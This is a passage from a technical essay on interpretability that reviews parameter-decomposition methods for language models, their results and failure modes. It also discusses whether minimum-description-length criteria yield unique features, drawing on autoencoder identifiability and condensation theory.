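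Braun and colleagues use the definition to suggest a new answer to what a network's features are, namely the properties of the input that activate particular mechanisms. "Cat or car" would count as a feature only if the network had a mechanism dedicated to that combination. A concept unknown to people could also count. A regularity in the text would not count if no weights acted on it.

Gradient descent can't minimize $L_{\text{MDL}}$ directly, for the same reason it can't minimize L0. Attribution-based parameter decomposition instead uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the network's output. It keeps the $k$ most influential components, trains them to reproduce that output, and penalizes high rank. It recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, with small errors. But every component took as much memory as the whole network, and the results were sensitive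 to settings such as $k$.

### Rank-one pieces and random removal

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the computation the method needs by splitting each weight matrix separately into rank-one matrices called subcomponents. They also replaced the gradient estimates and the choice of $k$ with small trained networks that predict how far each subcomponent can be removed without changing the output. Training then removes, by random amounts, the subcomponents predicted to be unimportant and penalizes any change in the output.

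One toy network computes 100 functions with only 50 neurons. The earlier, attribution-based method divided its output matrix into 100 components, roughly one per function. The newer stochastic method found 50 subcomponents that act together, which amounts to a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey attribute the earlier result to a poor choice of $k$, a number that the researcher picks.

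Another experiment tested for feature splitting. It used a toy network that compressed five features into two dimensions, with an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, inserted in the middle. A transcoder, a sparse model trained to imitate a layer's input–output behavior, could keep adding narrower latents for such a layer. The stochastic method used two subcomponents for the identity matrix, the fewest that can add up to it, and left the others with almost no weight.

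Splitting did appear in the 100-function network when the penalty on importance was too high. The follow-up work traced this to an error in the method that let predicted importances fall below zero, and the splitting largely disappeared after the error was corrected.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes an alternative method of this kind, local loss landscape decomposition. It finds sparsely used directions in the weights by reconstructing gradients for individual inputs rather than the weights themselves.

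### Adversarial parameter decomposition

In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published the version that they applied to a whole language model. It writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is whatever the subcomponents leave out. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate computations in superposition.

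At each token position, an auxiliary network reads the model's activations and predicts a causal importance $g_c$ for every subcomponent. An importance of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent there. An importance of 0 means that removing any part of it, in combination with any other unimportant parts, should leave the output unchanged. To check the prediction, training multiplies each subcomponent by a mask,

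$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1.$$

The mask is 1 when $g_c = 1$, whatever $r_c$ is, and can take any value from 0 to 1 when $g_c = 0$. The remainder $\Delta$ always has importance 0, so the model has to work with or without it.

Training minimizes a weighted sum of five losses.

| Loss | What it penalizes | Weight |
|---|---|---:|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changed predictions when the $r_c$ are random | 0.5 |
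| Adversarial reconstruction | Changed predictions when a search picks the most damaging $r_c$ | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | Needing many subcomponents at a position | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Frequency minimality | Needing the same subcomponent at many positions | $1 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Remainder | The squared size of $\Delta$ | $10^{7}$ |

Both reconstruction losses measure the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the masked model's. Random masks alone are a weak test because they may miss rare combinations that are damaging. The adversarial search adjusts the $r_c$ by gradient ascent to find such combinations.

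Importance minimality is the sum of $g_c^{\,p}$ over all subcomponents. The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the sum closer to a count of the subcomponents in use.

The auxiliary network has about 540 million parameters, based on the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list, while the weights it helps to decompose number 28 million. Neither of the description lengths in this line of work includes it. Leaving it out is fair if the sender tells the receiver which subcomponents matter, just as the receiver of latents doesn't need the encoder. But someone who wants to know which parts of the weights a new input will use needs the auxiliary network or has to find out by experiment.

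### Why penalize frequent use?

A rank-one matrix is simple, but it can contain two unrelated circuits if they never run at the same time. Importance minimality does not favor separating them, because wherever the model needs the joint piece, it would need one of the separate pieces instead. Bushnaq and colleagues give a theoretical example with 64 circuits in eight groups, where the circuits in each group add up to a rank-one matrix. A decomposition could stop at eight polysemantic pieces without being penalized.

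The frequency loss makes separation worthwhile. If $F_c$ is roughly the number of positions in a batch that need subcomponent $c$, the loss is proportional to

$$\sum_c F_c \log_2(1 + F_c).$$

A piece that the model needs at 1,000 positions adds about 9,970 to this sum. Two pieces, each needed at 500 positions, together add about 8,970.

The justification for the logarithm is an argument about precision. Suppose that the sender stores each number in a subcomponent to $b$ bits, which shifts the subcomponent by an amount proportional to $2^{-b}$. At every position that needs the subcomponent, the shift damages the output in proportion to its $n$-th power. The total damage is then proportional to $F_c\,2^{-nb}$, and to keep it below a fixed limit the sender needs

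$$b \ge \frac{1}{n}\log_2 F_c + \text{constant}.$$

With $n = 2$, a subcomponent that the model uses 1,024 times as often as another needs five more bits for each of its numbers. If the description of every position includes the weights in use there, the sender repeats those extra bits $F_c$ times, so the total grows as $F_c \log_2 F_c$.

The argument depends heavily on that last step. If a sender transmits the subcomponents only once, the extra precision adds bits only once, and frequent use adds almost none. The argument also assumes that equal shifts do equal damage in every subcomponent. Bushnaq and colleagues say they arrived at this form largely through trial and error, so the derivation is better read as a rationale for a penalty that worked.

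### The lookup table

The importance and frequency losses both reward using few, rarely needed components, which is easy to take too far. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition in which every input $x$ has its own invented low-rank component that produces the right output on $x$. This component has importance 1 on $x$ and 0 on every other input. One more component, which is never important, equals the network's weights minus all the invented components. The components add up exactly to the weights, and each input needs only one of them, but they form a giant lookup table that anyone could construct without looking inside the network.

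Braun and colleagues had described an early form of this in 2025, with one invented expert network per task. A remainder can make any set of components add up to the weights, which undercuts the same paper's claim that surplus components cannot help because they would break that sum.

A small example shows what excludes the lookup table. Suppose a layer passes on a two-dimensional input unchanged, and inputs come in only three directions, given by unit vectors $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ that are 120° apart. The sensible decomposition has one component of rank two, which every input needs. The lookup table has a piece $v_i v_i^\top$ for each direction, and each piece gives exactly the right output on its own input. The three pieces add up to 1.5 times the identity matrix, so subtracting them from the layer's weights leaves $-0.5$ times the identity.

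Under the formula for $L_{\text{MDL}}$, the sensible decomposition takes $2\alpha$ bits per input, because its rank is two and no bits are needed to select a component. The table takes 2 bits to select one of four components, plus $\alpha$ bits for a rank of one. The table is therefore the shorter description for any $\alpha$ above 2.

If the input is $v_1$ and the supposedly unimportant piece for $v_2$ is also switched on, the output becomes $v_1 - \tfrac12 v_2$, which is 32% too long and points 19° away from the right answer. With all three pieces on and the remainder off, the output is 1.5 times as long as it should be. The pieces for other inputs are clearly relevant to this one, and both random and adversarial masks would reveal this. However short the table is, it fails the rule that any combination of unimportant pieces must be removable.

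Counting the bits needed to describe the components would do only part of the same job. It would penalize a table with one component per input, just as counting the decoder's bits ruled out the memorizing dictionary for activations. The formula leaves these bits out because the components only have to be described once. Including them still wouldn't exclude a fixed set of simple experts, since the experts' share of the message shrinks as the data grows.

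The rule is also useful because it should let us combine explanations of single inputs into explanations of larger parts of the model. If one set of subcomponents explains the output on one input and another set explains it on a second, the union of the two sets should still explain the output on both.

### Grouping the pieces

Training produces rank-one subcomponents, each in a single matrix, while a mechanism may need several. To group them, Bushnaq and colleagues return to description length. For a division into $k$ groups, the cost is

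$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\big(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i\big),$$

where $s_i$ is the number of positions at which group $i$ is important and $r_i$ is its total rank. The logarithm covers the index of the group, for a receiver who already has the whole list of groups. The other term stands for the weights in the group, for someone who wants to understand a single position and has no list. The procedure starts with every subcomponent by itself and merges pairs, usually one of the cheapest available, until only one group is left. It then goes back to the point where merging stopped reducing the cost.

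Take two subcomponents that are each important at $s$ positions, and let $q$ be the share of those positions that they have in common. Apart, they cost $2s(\log_2 k + \alpha)$. Together, they form a group of rank two that is important wherever either one is, which is at $s(2 - q)$ positions. The merged cost is $s(2-q)(\log_2 k + 2\alpha)$, and merging pays if

$$\alpha < \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}.$$

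With $k = 10{,}000$ and 80% of positions in common, the limit is $4 \times 6.64 \approx 26.6$.

This follows only if the merged count means "either is important." But the printed formula for the change in cost represents the merged count with the symbol defined earlier for positions where both are important. Under that definition, merging would reduce the cost of every pair, and all the subcomponents would end up in one group. Bushnaq and colleagues do say in the text that a group is important whenever any of its members is.

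The limit on $\alpha$ varies widely with the overlap:

| Positions in common | Merge if $\alpha$ is below |
|---:|---:|
| 20% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 6.6 |
| 80% | 26.6 |
| 95% | 126 |
| 100% | no limit |

The choice of $\alpha$ therefore sets how often two subcomponents must work together to count as one unit, and Bushnaq and colleagues recommend choosing $\alpha$ by deciding on this threshold. The value of $\alpha$ also determines whether nested subcomponents merge. Suppose a subcomponent for birds is important at half of the positions where one for animals is, and nowhere else. The two merge if $\alpha$ is below $\log_2 k$, or about 13.3, and stay separate otherwise.

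The derivation ignores that merging two groups shortens the list of groups, which makes every index slightly shorter. In a model with 10,000 groups, of which about 205 are important at each position, one merger saves a total of about 0.03 bits per position. At $\alpha = 26.6$, this justifies merging two subcomponents that *never* occur together, as long as each is important at fewer than about one in 1,800 positions. Minimizing description length can therefore group rare, unrelated subcomponents together. A code with shorter indices for common groups would avoid most of this, because rare groups would then barely lengthen the other groups' indices.

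Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the groups in their results, because most subcomponents already made sense by themselves, and they did not tune $\alpha$ carefully. The procedure compares importance only at the same token position, so it can miss a mechanism whose parts act at different positions, such as an attention circuit that matches a query at one token with a key at another.

### Results on a small language model

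Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. They gave its 24 weight matrices 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were live at the end of training, meaning their average importance was above one millionth. The model needed about 205 (2.1%) of the live subcomponents at each position.

Just listing the indices of 205 subcomponents takes about 2,700 bits. A receiver who already has the network and the text can compute the output without them, so this isn't a short message in the ordinary sense. The method reduces the number of weights someone has to look at. Each subcomponent contains between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so 205 of them contain about 315,000 to 790,000, or 1–3% of the weights in the decomposition.

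Many of the subcomponents have clear roles. One in an attention layer is important on the word "it", and several in an MLP layer are important on the first character of an emoticon. The researchers changed the direction in which one of the emoticon subcomponents writes, which made the model complete emoticons as surprised faces, with limited effects elsewhere. They note that they picked this example because it looked easy, and that ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did better.

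The short description loses some of the model's ability. The original model has a prediction loss of 2.71. With only the important subcomponents switched on, the loss rises to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the importance threshold for keeping a subcomponent. The original model reached that level after 8–12% of its training.

Transcoders can do better than this. Transcoders trained to imitate the four MLP layers, each receiving the original model's activations, raised the loss by as little as 0.18. But when later transcoders received the outputs of earlier ones instead, these transcoders raised it by between 2.9 and 3.5. The parameter decomposition raised it by between 0.32 and 0.42 under every arrangement tested. So the transcoders had lower error at similar sparsity because they fit one test, and a decomposition that is less accurate on that test may still be closer to what the layers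 compute.

### Does the number of subcomponents level off?

Bushnaq and colleagues tested for splitting by repeating the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 in all four runs, and sparsity and reconstruction changed little. In transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

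This is the best evidence so far of a count that doesn't depend on dictionary size. One reason the method would behave this way is that an unnecessary narrow piece would disturb the output when switched on in the wrong context. The researchers report the same pattern in every other model they decomposed, across many settings.

It is less clear that the model has 6,500 to 7,000 units. The capacity test counts a subcomponent as live if it activates at least once per million tokens. Under a different definition, the run with the original capacity had 9,972 live subcomponents, about 3,000 more. The penalties also affect the count, and the researchers advise users of the method that too low a weight on the frequency loss tends to give fewer, more polysemantic subcomponents. All four runs also used rank-one matrices as units, and grouping them would reduce the count by an amount that depends on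 $\alpha$.

In a second check, the researchers took each piece in a smaller decomposition and looked for pieces in a larger one that write in a similar direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.5. More than one match suggests that the piece was split. Between the smallest and largest parameter decompositions, 2.7% of subcomponents had more than one match, compared with 57.0% of latents between the small and large transcoders.

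Part of this large gap may have another cause. Two runs of the parameter decomposition that differ only in random seed agree poorly, with an average best similarity of about 0.48 for the directions in which subcomponents write. If many subcomponents have no match above 0.5, few can have two. The stable count is therefore stronger evidence against splitting than the low rate of multiple matches.

In the discussion of *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, the forum post that announced the work, a reply concedes that the method would also have trouble separating many circuits that the model uses at every position. The method can find one such circuit. For example, attention to the previous token depends mainly on one query piece and one key piece, which are important at 97% and nearly 100% of positions. But two circuits that always run together are as hard to separate as two concepts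 that always occur together.

### What happens under a longer adversarial search?

The lookup table fails because some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues tested the language model's decomposition against the same standard by running the adversarial search for longer and measuring the KL divergence from the original predictions.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
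|---:|---:|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So after 160 steps, the search has made the predictions worse than uniform guessing by removing only "unimportant" weights.

Even a correct decomposition can be expected to show some failures of this kind. In a network with superposition, each idle circuit adds a little interference, and these contributions mostly cancel. An adversary can make the interference add up by keeping the positive contributions and removing the negative ones. To make this harder, the adversary in the evaluation had to use the same masks for all 128 passages in a batch. The failures still occurred, and Bushnaq and colleagues think a much more robust decomposition is possible.

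They have no fully satisfying answer to how robust a decomposition should be. They suggest considering which removals somebody might want to make, and on which inputs. This gives the researcher another tolerance to choose, besides the tolerated prediction error.

The length of an explanation depends heavily on whether the subcomponents it leaves out must stay fully off or can be partly on. After the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing bracket. A search for the smallest set of subcomponents that makes this prediction with everything else off found 14. The prediction failed completely once an adversary could switch some of the others partly back on. Pruning against an adversary gave a far larger set, and even the simpler case of predicting the bracket after "< u" took 162 subcomponents. The shortest description that gave the right output therefore left out most of what the prediction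 depends on.

### Larger models

*linkpost interpreting language model parameters* described the approach as more or less ready for models that people care about. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) got less encouraging results in *Weights Read and Write Features*, an outside test from September 2026 that applied the adversarial method to single matrices in larger models. To score the pieces, they showed a language model four examples that activate a piece and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. For a matrix in Gemma-2-2B, it was right 20% of the time on the adversarial method's pieces, which is the rate for guessing, and 62% of the time on pieces from their own method. The adversarial method's pieces were also more redundant, with much more overlap in the tokens that activate them.

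The adversarial method requires careful tuning, and Cao and colleagues, who developed a rival method, tested it on only one matrix per model, so their result may understate how well it can perform. Still, the result has a plausible explanation, which is that the adversarial method learns mostly from changes in the model's final predictions, and these are a weak and indirect signal about a matrix many layers earlier. When Cao and colleagues added a loss on the matrix's own output, the adversarial method improved but still performed worse than theirs.

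They observe that a weight matrix can be decomposed in many ways, and that the weights alone don't determine which decomposition reflects how the model works. They use activations to choose one, training a sparse autoencoder together with a set of rank-one weight pieces. Each latent switches one piece on or off. They also tested the losses that make the pieces add up to the weights and survive arbitrary removals, but left these losses out because their effects were mixed or negative.

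The drawback is that the method no longer rules out a lookup table. The researcher again sets in advance both the number of pieces (36,864 for the Gemma matrix) and the average number active (32). The questions about width and splitting that arise for sparse autoencoders would therefore also apply to these weight pieces.

### Short lists of weights and short computations

Even a perfectly robust decomposition would not give the shortest description of what a network computes. Bushnaq and colleagues minimize the description length of the weights in use, which they acknowledge is only a proxy for the length of the computation. They use the rank limit and the frequency loss as stand-ins for simplicity, but say they have no reason to think these are the best choices and know of no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

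The difference comes from the network's nonlinear steps. The subcomponents' weights add up, but their effects on the output don't necessarily. When several subcomponents feed the same neuron, the neuron applies its activation function to their sum, so the effect of one depends on the others. The 205 subcomponents at a typical position form about 21,000 pairs. If most pairs interacted in complicated ways, even a short list of subcomponents would need a very long explanation. Independent additivity was meant to prevent this in descriptions of activations, but the parameter methods have no equivalent.

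The graphs that Bushnaq and colleagues draw for individual predictions show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could compute the model's output from a graph alone. A preliminary look at the MLP layers suggests that subcomponents interact more simply than they could in the worst case. This may be because training favors simple interactions, since it is hard to remove subcomponents freely when many of them interact. The researchers describe this explanation as speculation and say the evidence for simple interactions is far from definitive.

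## Is there only one shortest description?

If two equally short descriptions divide a network into different units, description length doesn't determine which units are the features. This could happen because the ranking of descriptions by length changes with the code, or because one code allows several different descriptions of about the same length. There are theorems about both possibilities, but they rule out less disagreement than one might hope.

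### The invariance theorem

Kolmogorov complexity is the standard reply to the worry that description length depends on the code. Write $K_U(x)$ for the length of the shortest program that prints the string $x$ in programming language $U$. The invariance theorem says that for any two general-purpose languages $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every string $x$,

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c.$$

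This can be proved by putting an interpreter for $V$, written in $U$, in front of the shortest program for $x$ in $V$. The combined program runs in $U$, prints $x$, and is longer only by the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with $U$ and $V$ swapped. Since the interpreters don't depend on $x$, the constant they add becomes a negligible share of the total as strings get longer.

But choosing features means comparing two descriptions, and then the constant can matter a lot. Suppose that in $U$ the whole message is $d$ bits shorter with one dictionary than with another. In $V$, the first message may be up to $c$ bits longer and the second up to $c$ bits shorter, so the order is sure to stay the same only if $d > 2c$. With an interpreter of 10,000 bits, any advantage below 20,000 bits could disappear. Under the best joint code, the dictionary that kept the concepts A and B whole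 gave a message shorter by only one vector, which is 5,376 bits in a model of GPT-2's size and so below that threshold.

More data does not help choose between two dictionaries if programs can translate the latents of each into those of the other without loss. The complexities of the two messages then differ by at most about the length of the translation programs, however many tokens there are, and a change of language can outweigh that difference. Somebody could even design a language with a single instruction that prints their favorite dictionary, and the theorem would still apply to this contrived language.

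Interpretability researchers use codes that forbid most programs, including the one that sends the text and runs the network, because otherwise the shortest description would contain no features. The invariance theorem applies to general-purpose languages, not to these restricted codes, and the differences in description length between them can grow with the data. In the GPT-2 example, sending the active latents as a set instead of an ordered list saved about 288 bits per token. Researchers therefore have to give up the theorem's guarantee to get features, and the resulting ranking may depend on the details of the code they choose.

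The theorem also concerns only length. The shortest programs for the same output in two languages can be close in length but organized in completely different ways.

### Choices that move the minimum

The shortest description can change with the error tolerance. Suppose that dogs appear at 10% of positions and come in two equally common breeds, with vectors $v + 0.3w$ and $v - 0.3w$, where $v$ and $w$ are perpendicular and have length 1. A dictionary with the single latent $v$ takes $h(0.1) = 0.469$ bits per position and has a mean squared error of $0.1 \times 0.09 = 0.009$. A dictionary with one latent per breed takes $2h(0.05) = 0.573$ bits and has no error. If the tolerance is 0.01, both dictionaries are acceptable and the one with a single latent is shorter, but if it is 0.005, only the one with two latents is acceptable.

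Precision can also reverse a ranking. Compare a dictionary of 1,024 latents, 50 of them active, with one of 32,768 latents, 40 of them active. With 7 bits per value, the formula $L_0(B + \log_2 D)$ gives 850 bits for the narrow dictionary and 880 for the wide one. With 12 bits per value, it gives 1,100 for the narrow one and 1,080 for the wide one. Greater precision adds bits for every active latent, which favors the dictionary that uses fewer of them. Tolerance only partly determines precision, because a sender can use the same error allowance for coarser values or for fewer latents.

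For concepts A and B, three choices of permitted code led to three different verdicts on the same activations. The researcher also has to choose whether to describe the activations or the computation and, for weights, which clustering weight $\alpha$ to use.

Suppose, though, that researchers agreed on all of this. Would they then find the same features?

### Do separate runs find the same dictionary?

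A simple test is to train the same kind of autoencoder twice on the same data with different random seeds. Nelson and colleagues call the model identifiable if the two runs are certain to give nearly the same dictionary and latent values, apart from the order and sign of the latents.

An activation can have more than one shortest description even when the dictionary is fixed. Take three dictionary vectors in a plane, $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0, 1)$ and $c = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The activation $(2, 1)$ equals both $2a + b$ and $a + \sqrt{2}\,c$. Both descriptions are exact and use two active latents, so by the usual formula they have the same length. But a reader would conclude from the first that $b$ is present and from the second that it isn't. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, every encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs.

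They also give conditions that rule the problem out. No two latents may always occur together, the values of the active latents must vary freely enough, and the reconstruction error must be small on almost every input. The dictionary must also nearly preserve lengths: for any combination of the latents active on two inputs, their weighted sum must be about as long as the vector of their values. The three vectors in the plane are far from meeting this condition, since the values $1$, $1$ and $-\sqrt{2}$ form a vector of length 2 but give a weighted sum of zero. Under these conditions, two runs must agree approximately, and the disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

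Nelson and colleagues used the theory to improve the standard autoencoder. They first allowed negative latent values, then added a penalty that pushes the dictionary towards preserving lengths, then gave the encoder several steps of computation instead of one. On artificial data with 4,096 true directions, the version with all three changes recovered almost identical dictionaries and latents in every run. The table shows results for activations from Pythia-160M. All the autoencoders have 4,096 latents, 40 of them active. The right-hand column is the number of active latents that two runs have in common, divided by the number active in at least one of them.

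| Autoencoder | Error | Similarity of dictionary vectors | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative values allowed | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With length penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With multi-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

An overlap of 0.398 means that about 23 of the 40 active latents are the same in both runs. The lower three autoencoders all have the same description length under the usual formula, so the one with the lowest error is the best compressor, but it has the least overlap between runs. Nelson and colleagues think training causes the low overlap, because the same design works well on artificial data. They may be right, but the artificial data had a true dictionary by construction, while real activations may have many good dictionaries and no best one. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

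### Agreement between weight decompositions

The parameter decomposition of Bushnaq and colleagues finds roughly the same number of subcomponents in each run, a more stable count than that of any sparse autoencoder in this literature, but many of the subcomponents change, at least when compared as single vectors. Between two runs that differed only in seed, the average best cosine similarity was about 0.48 for the directions in which subcomponents write and about 0.52 for those from which they read, compared with about 0.81 for transcoders trained one layer at a time. The lower figures are still well above chance, since the best match among several hundred random directions in 768 dimensions would have a similarity of only a little over 0.1.

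Some of the disagreement may be harmless. The two-dimensional identity matrix can be split into two rank-one pieces along any pair of perpendicular directions. One run could split it along the horizontal and vertical axes, and another along the diagonals. The best similarity would then be 0.71, even though both runs found the same two-dimensional component. Comparing grouped components, or the matrices they add up to, would show how much of the disagreement is harmless in this way.

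The transcoders agree much better across seeds, but they were also the ones whose features kept splitting as width increased and whose errors grew when one fed into the next. So agreement across seeds doesn't match the other evidence about which method is closer to the network's computation.

Agreement between runs does not prove that the features found are correct. Principal component analysis gives the same answer on every run (as long as no two variances are equal), yet hardly anyone thinks that principal components are a language model's features. Two runs of a sparse autoencoder share the same data, loss and design, so both can go wrong in the same way, such as by mixing features because L0 is too low. Nelson and colleagues describe stability between runs only as a "pre-requisite" for finding the truth.

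### Storing information so that it can answer questions

A more ambitious approach changes the criterion for a good code so that the best codes must have similar parts. Eisenstat (2025) proposed such a theory in *Condensation*, aiming to say when two people who organize the same information well will end up with the same concepts.

Ordinary compression aims to reproduce everything. *Condensation and Relevance* (Demski, 2026) uses a weather diary to explain why this tends to mix information together. Suppose each day is sunny, cloudy or rainy with equal probability. A separate code for each day (0, 10 and 11) takes 1.67 bits on average. Five days have $3^5 = 243$ possible sequences, which fit into eight bits, or 1.6 per day. The joint code is shorter, but none of its bits belongs to a particular day, so you have to decode the whole block to find out Tuesday's weather. Demski compares this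 to polysemantic neurons.

In condensation, the sender stores the information in separate pieces, and a reader fetches only the pieces relevant to a question. The starting point is a list of variables $X_1, \dots, X_n$ that somebody may ask about. Each stored piece $Y_S$ has a scope $S$, the set of variables that it helps to determine, and the pieces whose scope includes a variable must be enough to reconstruct it. (Eisenstat calls the pieces latent variables, but they are not the latents of a dictionary.) For a question about a set $Q$ of variables, the reader fetches every piece whose scope overlaps $Q$. The amount of reading is the conditioned score,

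$$\chi(Q) = \sum_{S \cap Q \neq \emptyset} H\big(Y_S \mid \text{all pieces with a scope larger than and containing } S\big).$$

The score conditions each piece on the more general ones because a reader who fetches a specialized piece always fetches those too, so it needn't repeat what they contain. The score is always at least $H(X_Q)$, the entropy of the answer. If it equals $H(X_Q)$ for every question, the condensation is perfect.

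Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary Condensation*, gives an example with three words. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each word is then one of two equally likely options, "cat" or "dog" for animals and "hammer" or "saw" for tools. There are four bits, one for the topic and one for each word's identity within the topic. The table compares three ways of storing them.

| Question about | Entropy of the answer | One compressed block | Each word separately | Topic, plus one bit per word |
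|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One word | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Two words | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Plain compression is judged only on the question about all three words, so the block is as good as the solution with a separate topic. The block is worse under condensation because the reader has to fetch irrelevant bits, and separate words are worse because the reader gets the topic more than once. The topic's scope also matters. If it covers only words 2 and 3, the piece for word 1 has to include the topic again, so a question about words 1 and 2 takes four bits instead of three.

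### When do two condensations agree?

In *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, Gillen and Chiang (2026) state Eisenstat's main results in words. A perfect condensation exists only under demanding conditions. Each variable in a piece's scope must determine that piece on its own, just as any one of the three words reveals the topic. The pieces must also depend on each other only through more general pieces.

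Some simple data fail these conditions. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be fair coin tosses, and let $X_3$ be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Any two of these variables are independent, so no pair shares information that could be stored once, and each variable needs its own bit. Answering a question about all three then requires reading three bits, although the answer contains only two bits of information. Networks compute functions of this form, such as the parity tasks in Bereska and colleagues' experiment.

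When two perfect condensations of the same variables exist, they must agree in the following sense. A piece and all the more general pieces above it together determine the corresponding collection in the other condensation, and vice versa.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that individual pieces of two condensations match, as the three-word example shows. One person might write 0 for "cat" and "hammer" and 1 for "dog" and "saw". Another might use the same digits for animals but swap them for tools. Both condensations are perfect, but the first person's digit alone gives no information about the second person's, because the topic determines whether they are equal. The two digits have the same content only when each is combined with the topic. A researcher who compared features one at a time would therefore find no agreement between the digits.

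Real data would never satisfy the conditions exactly, so Eisenstat also proved an approximate version. It bounds how much uncertainty remains about a collection of pieces in one condensation, given a suitable and usually slightly larger collection in the other. The bound gets weaker the more the pieces depend on each other in ways that the more general pieces don't explain.

*Natural Latents* (2025) presents a related theory about a single shared variable. Its example is a gas in equilibrium, where any small region is enough to estimate the temperature and, given the temperature, distant regions are almost independent. Gillen and Chiang show that the exact agreement result for natural latents is a special case of the one for condensation, with one general piece, plus one specific piece for each variable.

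### What is still open in the theory

In *Research directions in condensation*, a 2026 post, Eisenstat lists conditions under which the approximate theorem gives a useful answer. There must not be too many pieces. Any sufficiently large group of variables in a piece's scope must nearly determine the piece. Any two families of pieces, each closed under adding more general pieces, must be almost independent given the pieces they have in common. For pieces to match one to one, the scopes within each condensation must also be well separated, meaning no two are nearly the same set. If only one condensation is well separated, each of its pieces corresponds to a group of pieces in the other. If neither is, each piece is still nearly determined by a small number of pieces in the other.

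Eisenstat's worked example uses dice with unknown biases. Each observation is the sum of two rolls from different dice, and each die contributes to many observations. The biases are the general pieces, and they satisfy the conditions when the numbers of dice and rolls are suitable. Eisenstat wants less artificial examples.

A random walk shows what happens without separation. The variables are the positions of a walker who moves one step left or right at a time. You can store the walker's position at some middle moment, then at a moment within each half, and so on down to single steps. Whichever moment you choose, the parts of the walk before and after it are independent once you know the position at that moment. So many schemes satisfy the independence condition exactly but use different moments. A position in one scheme has no counterpart in another, although a few positions in the other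 scheme nearly determine it.

Language seems more like this case than like the dice. A text has topics, subtopics and sentences with no clear gap between the scales, and Eisenstat describes the same difficulty for an image of a tree and its branches. If features are like this, two good descriptions of a network may contain nearly the same information without sharing a list of units.

*Relating almost perfect condensation conditions*, a 2026 reply to Eisenstat's post, examines how the conditions relate to compression. It shows that a score close to its minimum implies the conditions on reconstruction and independence. The reverse holds only under a stronger reconstruction condition, so some condensations that lead to agreement don't have especially short reading lists.

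The choice of code also matters in the version of the theory that uses strings instead of probabilities. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* considers random binary digits of which 70% are 1s. Each digit contains only 0.88 bits of information, but storing it as a separate string takes at least one bit. Storing the fact that 70% are 1s therefore saves nothing unless one groups digits together, and then answering a question about a single digit takes more bits. Demski suggests allowing symbols with fractional lengths, but hasn't worked this out fully.

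### Condensation scores for a language model

Kirchner applied the score to a small transformer and GPT-2 small. The variables were the words or tokens in a short stretch of text, and the candidate pieces came from activations at the last position. Kirchner decomposed these activations using a sparse autoencoder, principal components and random directions, then turned each feature into an on/off variable. A feature's scope was the set of positions whose tokens it was correlated with.

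The sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score on artificial data with seven planted concepts. It also beat principal components on the openings of children's stories, where its top feature fired on "once upon a time there was a".

The autoencoder lost on a task where GPT-2 had to notice a repeated word. The shared fact was which of 50 words came first. Kirchner allowed four features, and the autoencoder used each for a single word. If all 50 words are equally likely, four such features give only 0.56 bits of information about the word. Four independent features that are each on for 20% of words could give up to 2.9 bits, and the principal components were more like these. One could object that four features are too few for the autoencoder. Kirchner thinks the autoencoder splits one 50-way variable into many features with the same scope, and that the score correctly penalizes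 this.

Kirchner calls the score an evaluation metric, not evidence that concepts are real, and did not test whether two representations with good scores agree. Whether they agree is the part of the theory that bears on uniqueness, and a first test would only require training two autoencoders with different seeds.

Even a positive result would depend on which variables people want to ask about. Kirchner used token positions, but syntactic phrases or sections of a document would give different scopes and so different concepts. On random passages from the web, where positions have no fixed roles, no method found anything worth sharing between positions. The result also depends on how scope is assigned. In the small transformer, deleting the topic feature worsens the predictions of words 2 and 3 but not of word 1, because the model can't know the topic before it has read a word. The feature's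 scope is therefore words 2 and 3 if measured by its effect on the model, but all three words if measured by its correlation with the text. Condensation currently uses the text, so two researchers could agree perfectly about the structure of the data and still not know which parts of it the network uses.

### Several real patterns in the same data

In these theorems, disagreement between descriptions counts as a defect. Nelson and colleagues write that if two autoencoders find different candidate mechanisms, "they surely cannot both be correct". The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued for nearly the opposite in *Real Patterns* (1991).

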